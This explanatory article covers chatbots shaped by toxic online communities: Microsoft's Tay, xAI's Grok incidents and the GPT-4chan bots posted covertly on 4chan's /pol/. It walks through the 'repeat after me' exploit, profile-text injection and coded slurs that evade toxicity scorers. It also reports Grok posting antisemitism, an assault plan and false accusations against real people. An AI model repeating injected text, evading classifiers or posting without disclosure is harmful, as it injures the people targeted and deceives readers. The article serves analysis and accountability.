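# Chatbots trained on toxic online communities and released back into them

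## How a community's text gets into a chatbot and back to the community

Some chatbots are trained on an online community's posts and then post in that community. People have built them as products, as research and as pranks, and the cases that drew attention mostly involved communities with a lot of abuse. These bots raise questions about whether they do harm, whether anyone in the community agreed to take part, and who has a duty to prevent or stop them.

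Between 2016 and 2019, users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous English-language forum 4chan, wrote more than 130 million posts, which researchers saved. A YouTuber later used the saved posts to train a program called GPT-4chan, and in 2022 its posts appeared in /pol/ threads alongside those of human users, according to the AI magazine The Gradient (2022). Its readers were users of the same board that had supplied its training text, possibly including some of the people who wrote it.

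### What a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

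Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The Gradient compares this to autocomplete. If insults usually follow a certain kind of remark in the training text, an insult is the likely continuation, and the model will write one.

To train a model, the developer feeds it real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a broad collection of text and gives the model its grammar and general knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. It costs far less, so one person with a forum's archive and a freely available model can do it.

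Forum text can also enter a chatbot during pretraining without anyone choosing that forum. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), a study of coded political language, considers it likely that the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 included right-wing extremist content, since earlier work had found such content in the data of its predecessor, GPT-2. *OPT* (2022) reports that its 175-billion-parameter model produced toxic text more often than two comparable models. The developers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the pretraining data were the cause, but they did not train a second model without those posts to check.

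### Three routes from the forum to the bot

A community can shape a chatbot through live conversations it learns from, archived posts it is trained on, or text it reads at run time. The influence ends up in a different place in each case, so what an operator has to switch off also differs.

In live learning, a bot changes its replies after release based on what users say to it. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, is the usual example. The bot may update its model's parameters or something simpler, such as a store of phrases that users have sent. Its replies can change within minutes or hours, and a few determined users can supply most of what it learns. To stop this, the operator must switch off the updating and then restore an earlier copy of the bot, because switching off the updating doesn't remove what the bot has already learned.

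Archive training uses a stored record of a community's past posts, and the model does not change afterwards. GPT-4chan was trained this way. The process is slow because somebody first has to collect the record, and the bot then writes in the community's style as it was when the record ended. An operator can stop the bot from posting, but cutting it off from new posts would not remove the community's influence, which is stored in the model's parameters. Anyone with a copy of the model file can start the bot again.

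With run-time reading, a bot takes in current posts as it writes a reply, without changing the model itself. Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, is the prominent case. The posts go into the prompt, the text that the model continues. They affect replies within seconds and stop affecting them once they leave the prompt. To end their influence, the operator only has to cut off or filter the feed, unless the bot also saves notes from one conversation to the next.

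Real bots combine these routes. A bot that replies in a thread has to read at least the post it is answering, so nearly every forum bot reads some of the community's text at run time, however it was trained. *OPT* tested three models, and all three wrote toxic continuations more often as the prompts became more toxic. A hostile thread can therefore draw hostile replies from a model whose developer never used text from that forum.

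The routes also determine how fast a feedback loop could run, in which a bot's posts change a community's text and that text then shapes the bot or its successor. If a bot reads posts while it runs, the loop can happen within a single thread. For a model trained on an archive, someone has to save the forum again, including the bot's posts, and train a new model on the result.

### /pol/ and its archive

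An imageboard is a forum, usually anonymous, where a user opens a thread with an image and a short message and others reply. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) describe how 4chan works in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. Users don't need an account, and most post as "Anonymous". Each board holds a limited number of live threads. A reply moves a thread to the top of the list, up to 300 times on /pol/, and every new thread pushes the least recently active one off the bottom. 4chan keeps the dropped thread for seven days and then deletes it.

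Covert deployment means letting a bot post among people without telling them it is a bot. On most platforms, this requires an account with a plausible history. A bot needs little disguise on /pol/, where the only routine clues to a poster's identity are a flag for the country of their IP address and an ID that links their posts within a single thread.

/pol/ also has no likes or votes. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reply is the only recognition a poster can get, which may encourage people to write the most inflammatory thing they can think of. In the paper's data, 57% of /pol/ posts never received a direct reply.

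The board's full name is "Politically Incorrect", and 4chan treats it as a containment board, a place for material that would disturb the other boards. Hine and colleagues searched its posts for words from a list of more than 1,000 hate terms and found at least one in 12% of them, compared with 2.2% of a sample of tweets. Eight years later, Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini ran a trained classifier over about 477,000 posts collected from May 2024 on, and it classified 11.2% as hateful (*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, 2025). The two figures don't necessarily confirm each other, because the methods differ and the classifier was weak on some categories of hate. Its macro-F1, an average over all categories with a maximum of 1, was 0.58 in its developers' own tests, and nobody had labelled the 4chan posts by hand to check its accuracy on them.

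Papasavva and colleagues published an archive of 134.5 million posts from over 3.3 million threads, written between 29 June 2016 and 1 November 2019. Their program fetched the list of live threads every five minutes. When a thread dropped off the list, the program copied its final state before 4chan deleted it. Each line of the file contains one whole thread, so a model can learn how people reply to each other as well as how they write individual posts.

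The archive is incomplete. About 6% of the threads disappeared before the program could copy them, apparently because moderators had removed them, so the archive lacks some of the content that even /pol/ would not tolerate. It is also missing 22 days because of breakdowns. About 27% of the posts included an image, but the archive leaves the images out, so a model trained on it gets many replies to pictures it has no access to.

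### What a toxicity score measures

Papasavva and colleagues also added scores from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to every post that contained text. A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 for how abusive a text is likely to seem. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation.

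Building the scorer resembles building a chatbot. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a later version than the one that produced the /pol/ scores. They pretrained a language model on web text and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then trained it further on 38 million records labelled by human raters. The model estimates the label that raters would give a new comment. However, in the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments.

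According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, and the scores match neither the share of people who object nor the severity of the abuse. The best-known number about the archive, that 37% of /pol/ posts scored above 0.5, therefore does not mean that 37% of the posts are toxic. The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and the figure is useful for comparison with other text scored by the same version of Perspective.

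It also doesn't fit well with how others use the archive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), an experiment on pretraining, treats 4chan text as "(almost) completely toxic data". Either the scorer misses most of the toxicity or much of the board is ordinary talk, and probably both are true to some degree.

The scorer rates some texts too high and others too low. It receives a text without information about the speaker, the target or the thread, so a person who quotes a slur to object to it can score as an abuser. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and report that it also scores African-American English and reclaimed slurs too high. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that an older version scored "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" at 32% and the same sentence with "a French man" at 3%. Irony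 is also hard to detect. Hine and colleagues conceded that some of the hate terms they counted might be ironic, and human readers often cannot tell whether a post on /pol/ is ironic.

Coded language lowers toxicity scores. In September 2016, after Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, /pol/ users launched "Operation Google", in which they replaced racial slurs with the names of technology companies. Hine and colleagues found that the word "google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on the board, though the campaign barely registered on Twitter. Code words with a hidden meaning for insiders are called dogwhistles. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* reports a test in which researchers filled the gap in 237 templates for hateful sentences with a dogwhistle, a slur or the ordinary name of a group, making 7,665 sentences. Perspective scored the dogwhistle versions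 lowest. Surprisingly, slurs scored lower on average than the ordinary names, perhaps because Perspective did not recognise some of them as words for groups of people. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) explains that many dogwhistles are also everyday words, such as "soy", which can be an ingredient or a sneer at liberal men.

This is a problem for bots trained on /pol/, because a bot that has picked up the board's code words will score lower than the meaning of its posts warrants. A researcher who compares a forum's scores before and after a bot arrives could therefore miss the change that matters.

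The score also affects which text reaches a chatbot. Hartmann and colleagues found that developers, including Google and DeepMind, had used Perspective to remove flagged text before pretraining, and that the field then evaluated models with the same tool, which hid its mistakes. Jigsaw also retrained the scorer without notice. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The /pol/ scores date from one week in January 2020. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat them.

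Some researchers now use a language model to label posts instead. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini on more than 335,000 Reddit posts and classed 30.0% of those in communities polarised over AI as toxic, against 4.4% in general AI communities. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 37% for /pol/.

### Kinds of evidence

Case reports describe what one bot wrote and how people reacted. A single case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Because nobody can observe the same forum without the bot, it is hard to separate the bot's effect from whatever else happened that week. The account may also come from the person who ran the bot.

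Controlled experiments on models remove that difficulty for the effect of forum text on a model, but they do not show how the model then affects readers. In these experiments, a researcher trains versions of a model on different amounts of forum text and compares their behaviour. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, for example, varied the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data. Researchers can use theory and simulation to study what experiments have not, such as many rounds of a feedback loop, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

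An experiment can test whether bots harm people by assigning bots to some threads or users at random, but it raises the question of consent if the participants do not know about the bots. Observational studies avoid adding new bots, but their evidence about cause and effect is less certain. For example, Hine and colleagues found that for 14% of the YouTube videos linked from /pol/, comments peaked while users were discussing the video in the thread, but they noted that this did not by itself prove a raid from the board.

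Surveys record what people say they would accept. Ethics codes and court rulings set out duties that a profession or a court recognises. These sources don't measure damage, and they don't need to, because a researcher can wrong people by using them without asking, even if no one comes to harm. The records of platforms and regulators show which rule applied to a particular bot and what somebody did about it, but they cover only the bots that somebody noticed.

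## Case reports: Tay on Twitter and Grok on X

Microsoft had to silence Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and xAI had to silence Grok on X in July 2025, because the chatbots were posting hateful text. Both companies blamed users' input, at least in part. The users' words reached the public through different mechanisms in the two cases. People often describe both as a chatbot learning hateful language from its users, but for Tay that is probably mostly wrong.

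### Tay's launch and shutdown

With Tay, Microsoft tried to repeat the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says some 40 million people were using XiaoIce by 2016. According to Fortune (2016), XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo but chatted with only 15 million of them. Some users turned to it after a break-up or the loss of a job, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots.

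Microsoft wanted to know whether a bot like XiaoIce would do as well in a very different culture. Fortune pointed out that XiaoIce had learned language from a heavily censored internet, where local watchdogs would probably have shut down anybody who tried to troll it. Its good record in China was therefore weak evidence about what would happen on Twitter.

Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was just for entertainment, though Microsoft would use whatever it learned to "inform future products". CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that the bot recorded details users shared, such as their nickname, ZIP code and relationship status, and that Microsoft could keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. That slogan probably contributed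 a lot to the later belief that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist.

Microsoft disclosed little about the training data. According to Tay's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, the main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote other material. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later said that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot.

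Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March 2016, on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to an amateur reconstruction from 4chan threads and cached tweets, the first /pol/ thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 that morning. For some hours /pol/ users tried to provoke the bot, but got little besides some laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that if a message began with "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever followed. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions and a working example on /pol/.

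Tay's account posted Holocaust denial, praise for Hitler and a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that the bot also directed a sexist insult at the game developer Zoë Quinn, who had already suffered a great deal of online abuse. In *TayAndYou*, a critique of the bot's design, Smerity counts more than 96,000 tweets in a single day. Microsoft took the bot offline about 16 hours after launch, so it averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute, too many for anyone to check before they appeared. The company deleted many of the offensive tweets, but users had already taken screenshots.

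In its first statement, on 24 March, Microsoft described Tay as a machine learning project and explained, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In his apology a day later, Lee instead emphasized that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

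### Whether Tay learned from its users

Most of the evidence that has come to light can be explained without assuming that what some users typed to Tay altered what it later wrote to others. The common account, however, is that Twitter users did change the bot. The BBC's *Tay* attributed the bot's views to nurture rather than nature, and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Microsoft as crowdsourcing its training data, using people's replies to refine the model.

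In the "repeat after me" tweets, Tay posted the sentence a user had sent it, and it would have done the same in the first minute after launch. Ingram explains that Tay, like some chatbots of the 1990s, was designed to repeat users' statements to keep them talking. The Guardian judged at the time that Tay was in most cases only repeating other people's inflammatory statements. The blogger behind the reconstruction first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and could be used in later replies, but withdrew the claim the same day after searching for such a reply and finding none.

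Smerity offers a different explanation for the offensive replies that users had not dictated. Many of Tay's most noticed tweets, witty or offensive, were near copies of tweets that people had written before the launch, including one from a month earlier. On this view, toxic training data had made the bot toxic before any user talked to it. Smerity gives examples but no count, so the share of copied tweets is unknown. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay described it as a search engine and "NOT AI". Nobody can check that claim, but it fits a bot that looked up old tweets and reused them. If Smerity is right, the cleaning and filtering that Microsoft advertised had missed a lot.

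Tay also had a small set of remarks for pictures in which it detected a face. Users could search for a photograph that would trigger an insulting remark.

Tay seems to have composed other replies itself. When a user asked about a comedian's religion, for example, Tay answered with a garbled sentence that connected atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler. The sentence has the form of an ordinary biographical statement with the wrong names in it. A program that strings together associated words could write this without any hostile teaching. Business Insider found that users had obtained some, but not all, of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat them, and The Verge noted that some of the stranger ones came unprompted, but neither outlet could say how many.

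It would be evidence of learning if Tay had answered the same question more hatefully in the evening than in the morning, or had used one user's phrase in a reply to a stranger who had not mentioned it. Microsoft has the logs needed to test this but has not published them. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after launch. The best evidence that it did learn is Microsoft's phrase "as it learns", which may have meant only that engineers would later use the conversations to improve the bot. Live learning may explain some of the tweets, but the repeat function is enough to explain the worst ones that anybody has traced.

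Lee's apology did not identify the vulnerability, so Microsoft has not confirmed that it was the repeat function. The company also did not reveal what kind of model Tay used, which public data it had mined, whether the bot updated itself during the day, or how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive. Without that last number, it is impossible to tell whether most of Tay's tweets were offensive or only the few hundred that were widely shared as screenshots.

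The /pol/ threads partly support the phrase "coordinated attack". Users publicly shared a working method and encouraged each other to use it. But before that they had spent hours provoking Tay at random, which suggests they found the method by luck, with little planning.

Critics also disagreed with Microsoft about the filters. Ingram wrote that the company had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racist labels, while Lee described a lot of filtering. Both may be accurate, because a bot can have rules about topics and still let slurs through. Tay had at least one such rule, a fixed response about GamerGate, the controversy in which Quinn had been a target. The artificial intelligence expert Azeem Azhar told Business Insider that Microsoft could have blocked a list of words, narrowed the range of replies, or had people approve replies for the first few days. A block list would have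 stopped the crudest repetitions, but not politely worded praise of Hitler's policies.

### Other bots that users spoiled, and Tay's successor

Microsoft could have learned from two earlier bots. In 2014, the chatbot in Bot or Not, an online guessing game that reused what players typed, also turned racist. In 2015, Coca-Cola launched a bot that reposted messages from fans, and the media company Gawker got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Ingram cites the Coca-Cola case as a precedent for Tay. It is a close one, because neither Gawker's trick nor the one used on Tay required the bot to learn anything.

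A less famous bot provides better evidence of live learning than anything public about Tay. In March 2016 a developer described on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, how a bot had begun to post racist remarks a day or two after its release. The developer searched the logs, traced the hostility to one abusive user, and left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Some months later the remarks had become rarer but still appeared occasionally. This is one person's account of one bot, but the developer had the logs. It illustrates how a single user can supply much of what a small bot learns, and how slowly other conversations dilute that influence.

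Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo, which it launched in December 2016 on Kik, where people chat with a bot in private messages. Private chat removes much of the reward for trolling, because only the person who provokes an offensive reply sees it, unless they publish it. Zo still made a hostile remark about the Quran to a BuzzFeed News reporter.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is much more capable than Tay, and it is more deeply integrated into X, formerly Twitter, than Tay ever was into Twitter. A user who tags @grok in a post, often to ask whether something is true, usually gets a public reply of under 450 characters. The model generates the reply from a prompt that combines xAI's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's question and posts from the thread.

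In the weeks before the incident, Elon Musk, who owned both xAI and X, complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend xAI changed the published system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to make politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

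On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces a well-known series of them to a troll account with a Jewish surname that had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. Grok linked such surnames to hatred of white people. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in answer to a further question it approvingly described the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and later said this was satire, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

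Some posts targeted living people. Grok claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the children's deaths. At another user's request, it wrote a plan for breaking into the home of the political commentator Will Stancil and sexually assaulting him. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reported that Stancil said he was considering a lawsuit. These posts harmed the people they named, whether or not anyone else on X became more hateful, because a widely read account had published threats or accusations against them.

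xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds the @grok bot had brought back a set of outdated instructions. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. That puts the end at around 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, or 6 p.m. on the east coast, which is when, by Czopek's timeline, Grok's account started to disown the earlier posts. On timing, then, the company's story agrees with the public record.

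xAI's engineers ran tests, including ones in which they removed parts of the instructions, and traced the behaviour to three lines:

- One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

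According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to be engaging. They also made it reinforce leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. The line about tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

Chatbots tend to answer toxic prompts with toxic text. Companies train them to resist this tendency, but the line about tone instructed Grok to follow it.

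### Whether the underlying model was at fault

xAI blamed the instructions and cleared the language model itself, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* reported. This combines two claims. One is that nothing in the model changed on 7 July, and that new instructions set off the posts. The other is that the model's training had no part in what happened. The first is plausible, while the evidence for the second is poor.

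The timing supports the first claim, since the worst posts appeared within a day of the update. Retraining a model takes much longer than editing a prompt, and Grok's behaviour was known to shift quickly when its instructions changed. The New York Times asked Grok the same political questions at different times and found that xAI's updates up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. According to The Decoder's summary of the tests, simple prompt changes accounted for most of the shifts. Alex Mahadevan, an AI and journalism specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

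The same tests count against the second claim. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, whatever its instructions, so training limits what a prompt can change. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can produce antisemitic arguments only if the model can write them and doesn't refuse. Mahadevan noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. One expert thought that a real fix would probably require retraining and that filters and prompt changes were "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. But the expert said this before xAI had published its explanation.

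xAI's explanation doesn't fit some of the posts well. Engadget reported that Grok had in some cases produced Nazi references without prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called the company's explanations "easily falsified". In the thread about the flood, the troll's cruel post may have set the tone, but according to Czopek, Grok introduced the subject of Jewish surnames, using a phrase from an existing antisemitic meme. Grok couldn't have got a theory about Jews just by copying the post's tone, so it must have got it from its training, from other posts it took in, or from both.

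xAI had added permission to be politically incorrect to Grok's published prompt only days before the incident. That permission is not among the three lines the company blamed, but xAI removed it afterwards from Grok 3, the model then in use. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, released late on 9 July, had a similar permission in its prompt, yet Grok 4 did not produce a second outbreak on the same scale. This mildly supports xAI's view that the old instructions mattered more, but it can't settle the question because xAI had by then replaced the model as well as the instructions.

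The company's story also changed during the week. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI had acted to block hate speech before it was posted and that users' reports helped it to "update the model", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which moved the blame towards users. Two days later the company blamed the outdated code. The last two explanations are compatible, since instructions to mirror users would make a bot easy to manipulate. But if Grok is too eager to please even without those lines, the fault lies at least partly in its training.

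The Decoder reported that one of Grok's offensive posts also included an explanation, which credited Musk's "recent tweaks" with letting it write such things. This can't be treated as testimony, because a language model asked about its own behaviour writes a likely-sounding answer, and many people on X were already blaming Musk's changes.

xAI had given narrow explanations before. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The May explanation is convincing, because a model doesn't ordinarily answer a baseball question that way unless something in its instructions tells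 it to. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. If the July instructions really arrived through a separate piece of code, reading the published prompt may not have been enough to reveal what Grok had been told.

A company's account of its own failure is most useful for what only the company can know, such as when an update went live and what it contained. It is also more credible where it is embarrassing. xAI gained nothing by publishing an instruction that tells a bot not to worry about causing offence, and Lee's admission of a critical oversight did not help Microsoft. Such accounts are much less reliable about what else contributed, because each company had a reason to prefer a small cause that it could fix over a large one, such as toxic training data, that would have discredited the product. xAI identified the lines in the instructions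 that it blamed but did not publish the test results behind that conclusion. To check it, outsiders would need to run that day's version of the model on the same threads, with and without those lines, and then give the same instructions to another company's model.

### Grok's public replies since then

In a statement of 15 July 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. The company also found that when users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The surname answers are a small, real example of a feedback loop through run-time reading. Grok's posts of 8 July led to news stories and jokes, and a newer model read those and repeated the name, although xAI had by then removed the old instructions.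 xAI then adjusted the prompts again.

Grok later praised Musk extravagantly, ranking him above Isaac Newton for genius and above Jesus as a role model (InternetUA, 2026). Around the turn of 2026, users gave it photographs of women, and in some cases children, and asked it to turn them into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly in reply, directly harming the people pictured.

A Grok incident in August 2026 was much closer to Tay's. Users put inflammatory text in their X profiles and induced Grok to repeat it in public, which added one step to the "repeat after me" method used on Tay more than ten years earlier. Grok was a far more advanced system but had the same weakness. It posted a false accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material, and a call for his assassination. When users asked for an explanation, Grok attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch", according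 to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model is supposed only to read. That term may overstate what happened, since Grok repeated a profile on request, and the explanation again came from the bot itself.

Grok does not reliably agree with its owner or with the most vocal users on X. Landymore (2026) reports in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that in November 2026 Grok criticised Musk in a public reply for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on the platform. The replies that make the news are a poor sample in either direction, since a bot that answers an enormous number of questions will give some striking answers.

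Some of the posts around Grok on X are still hostile. Ben-David (2026) reported in *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic* that the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, examined posts containing the word "Jew" over 12 hours and classed nearly three-quarters as antisemitic. The group relied on its own judgement, the period was short, and the search word may favour hostile posts. Even so, a bot that looks up posts on that subject will find plenty of abuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the British regulator Ofcom was still concerned in October 2026 about how X handled illegal hate.

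### The two cases by route

With both Tay's repeat function and the profile trick of 2026, a user wrote the hateful sentence and the bot published it unchanged. The bot added its name and its audience, so the user also got the joke of making a company's official account say something vile. A platform can test for this before release, because the input and the output are the same text.

According to xAI, users set the tone in July 2025, and Grok then wrote arguments, and a plan for an assault, that no user had typed. This is worse in one respect, because users who made vague hostile requests got specific replies. It is also harder to test for in advance, because the output depends on the combination of instructions, thread and model.

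A hostile post could affect a reply only if Grok read the post when generating that reply. But xAI's instructions applied to every thread, so they could cause bad replies in many separate threads on the same day.

The companies also handled repairs differently. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system around it and had the bot posting again within days. Microsoft never permanently restored Tay. A repeat command is easy to delete, so Tay could presumably have returned within the week if that had been the only problem. Microsoft may have found something worse in the data or in the replies Tay composed, or it may have decided that the name was too damaged to reuse.

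## Case report: GPT-4chan on the /pol/ board

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, trained GPT-4chan on the /pol/ archive, so he knew it would post hateful text. Microsoft and xAI did not intend their chatbots to do this. In spring 2022 Kilcher let GPT-4chan post on /pol/ for about three days without telling users it was a bot, and he revealed this in a video on 3 June. The source of its hateful language is clear, unlike in Tay's case, but GPT-4chan's activity on the board is harder to check because nearly every published detail comes from Kilcher's video.

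### How Kilcher made the model

Kilcher began with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the release was a first step towards an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Kathryn Cramer, a data science student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that Kilcher had to use GPT-J because GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of bot. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off a customer, but anyone who had downloaded GPT-J could train it on whatever they liked.

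Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J for one epoch, a single pass through the archive of 134.5 million posts, according to the model card, a short document published with the model (ykilcher, *GPT-4chan*). The Next Web reports that he also built the board's thread structure into the system so the model could reply to a particular post. Under his Reddit announcement (ykilcher, *This is the worst AI ever*), one person who had tried the model pasted in a whole thread it had written, with post numbers and replies that quoted earlier posts.

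A model that sees each post only once is less likely to copy it word for word, but some texts appear in the archive many times. One Reddit user typed "My name is John" and got back a complete copypasta, a passage that forum users copy and repost as a joke. So GPT-4chan probably repeated some old posts, as Tay seems to have done.

Copying can't explain replies about recent events, though. Kilcher said in the video that the model could talk coherently about events long after its training data ended, and the archive was two and a half years old by the time the bots ran. Most likely, the model picked up the news from the thread it was replying to and discussed it with the vocabulary and attitude it had learned in training.

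The model card also recommends settings for choosing words. Before a program picks a token, it can sharpen the model's probabilities with a number called the temperature, T:

new probability of a token ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

At the recommended temperature of 0.8, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.4 times as likely. A second setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Both settings make the text less erratic and more typical of the training data, so it contains more of /pol/'s stock phrases. The model card recommends these settings to people who download the model, and the bots may have used different ones.

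Kilcher said in his video that "the model was good, in a terrible sense," because it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust. After researchers had criticised the release, he told Vice that it was quite hard to make the model say anything targeted and that it usually misbehaved in odd ways. Both descriptions can be true, because training on forum posts teaches a model to sound like the forum, but following instructions takes different training.

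### Three days on /pol/

According to The Next Web, which retells the video's account of the deployment in the most detail, Kilcher started with a single bot. He made its posts appear to come from the Seychelles, so they carried that country's flag. The bot soon posted in so many threads that users began to wonder about it.

After a day Kilcher started nine more bots and ran them alongside the first for 24 hours. In that time the bots wrote more than 15,000 posts, by his count more than 10% of everything posted on the board that day. By the time the first bot had run for 48 hours, many users had recognised it as a bot, and he turned it off. He then changed the bots and ran them for another day. In *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, Vee (2022) mentions only "a few adjustments" before this second run. By the end the bots had written over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

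The press accounts give no dates for these events. A Reddit user later linked to a collection of the Seychelles bot's posts from 16 to 19 May 2022. If the second run used the same flag, the 48-hour run and the further day both fit within those four dates, with a break of at most about a day between them.

Kilcher's main figures are consistent with each other. If ten bots wrote 15,000 posts in a day, each wrote 1,500, or about one a minute. The Next Web puts the board's traffic at around 150,000 posts a day, while the archive of 2016 to 2019 averages about 110,000. The bots' posts would then be between 10% and 14% of a day's total, so his claim of more than 10% is plausible.

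### Why the published counts differ

Vice attributes the 15,000 posts to nine bots, while The Next Web's wording suggests ten. Kilcher had spoken of nine *other* bots, so it is unclear whether the 15,000 includes the first bot's posts. At 1,500 posts per bot, including them or not changes the total by only about a tenth.

Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, writes that ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and that their posts made up 10% of all posts on the board. The two periods are probably the two days when all ten bots ran, excluding the day the first bot ran alone. Mellor uses the 10% figure more loosely than Kilcher, who gave it for the single day with 15,000 posts. The Algorithmic Bridge puts all 30,000 posts within 48 hours, perhaps by mistaking the first bot's 48 hours for the whole deployment. The Gradient and Vee say only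 "a few days".

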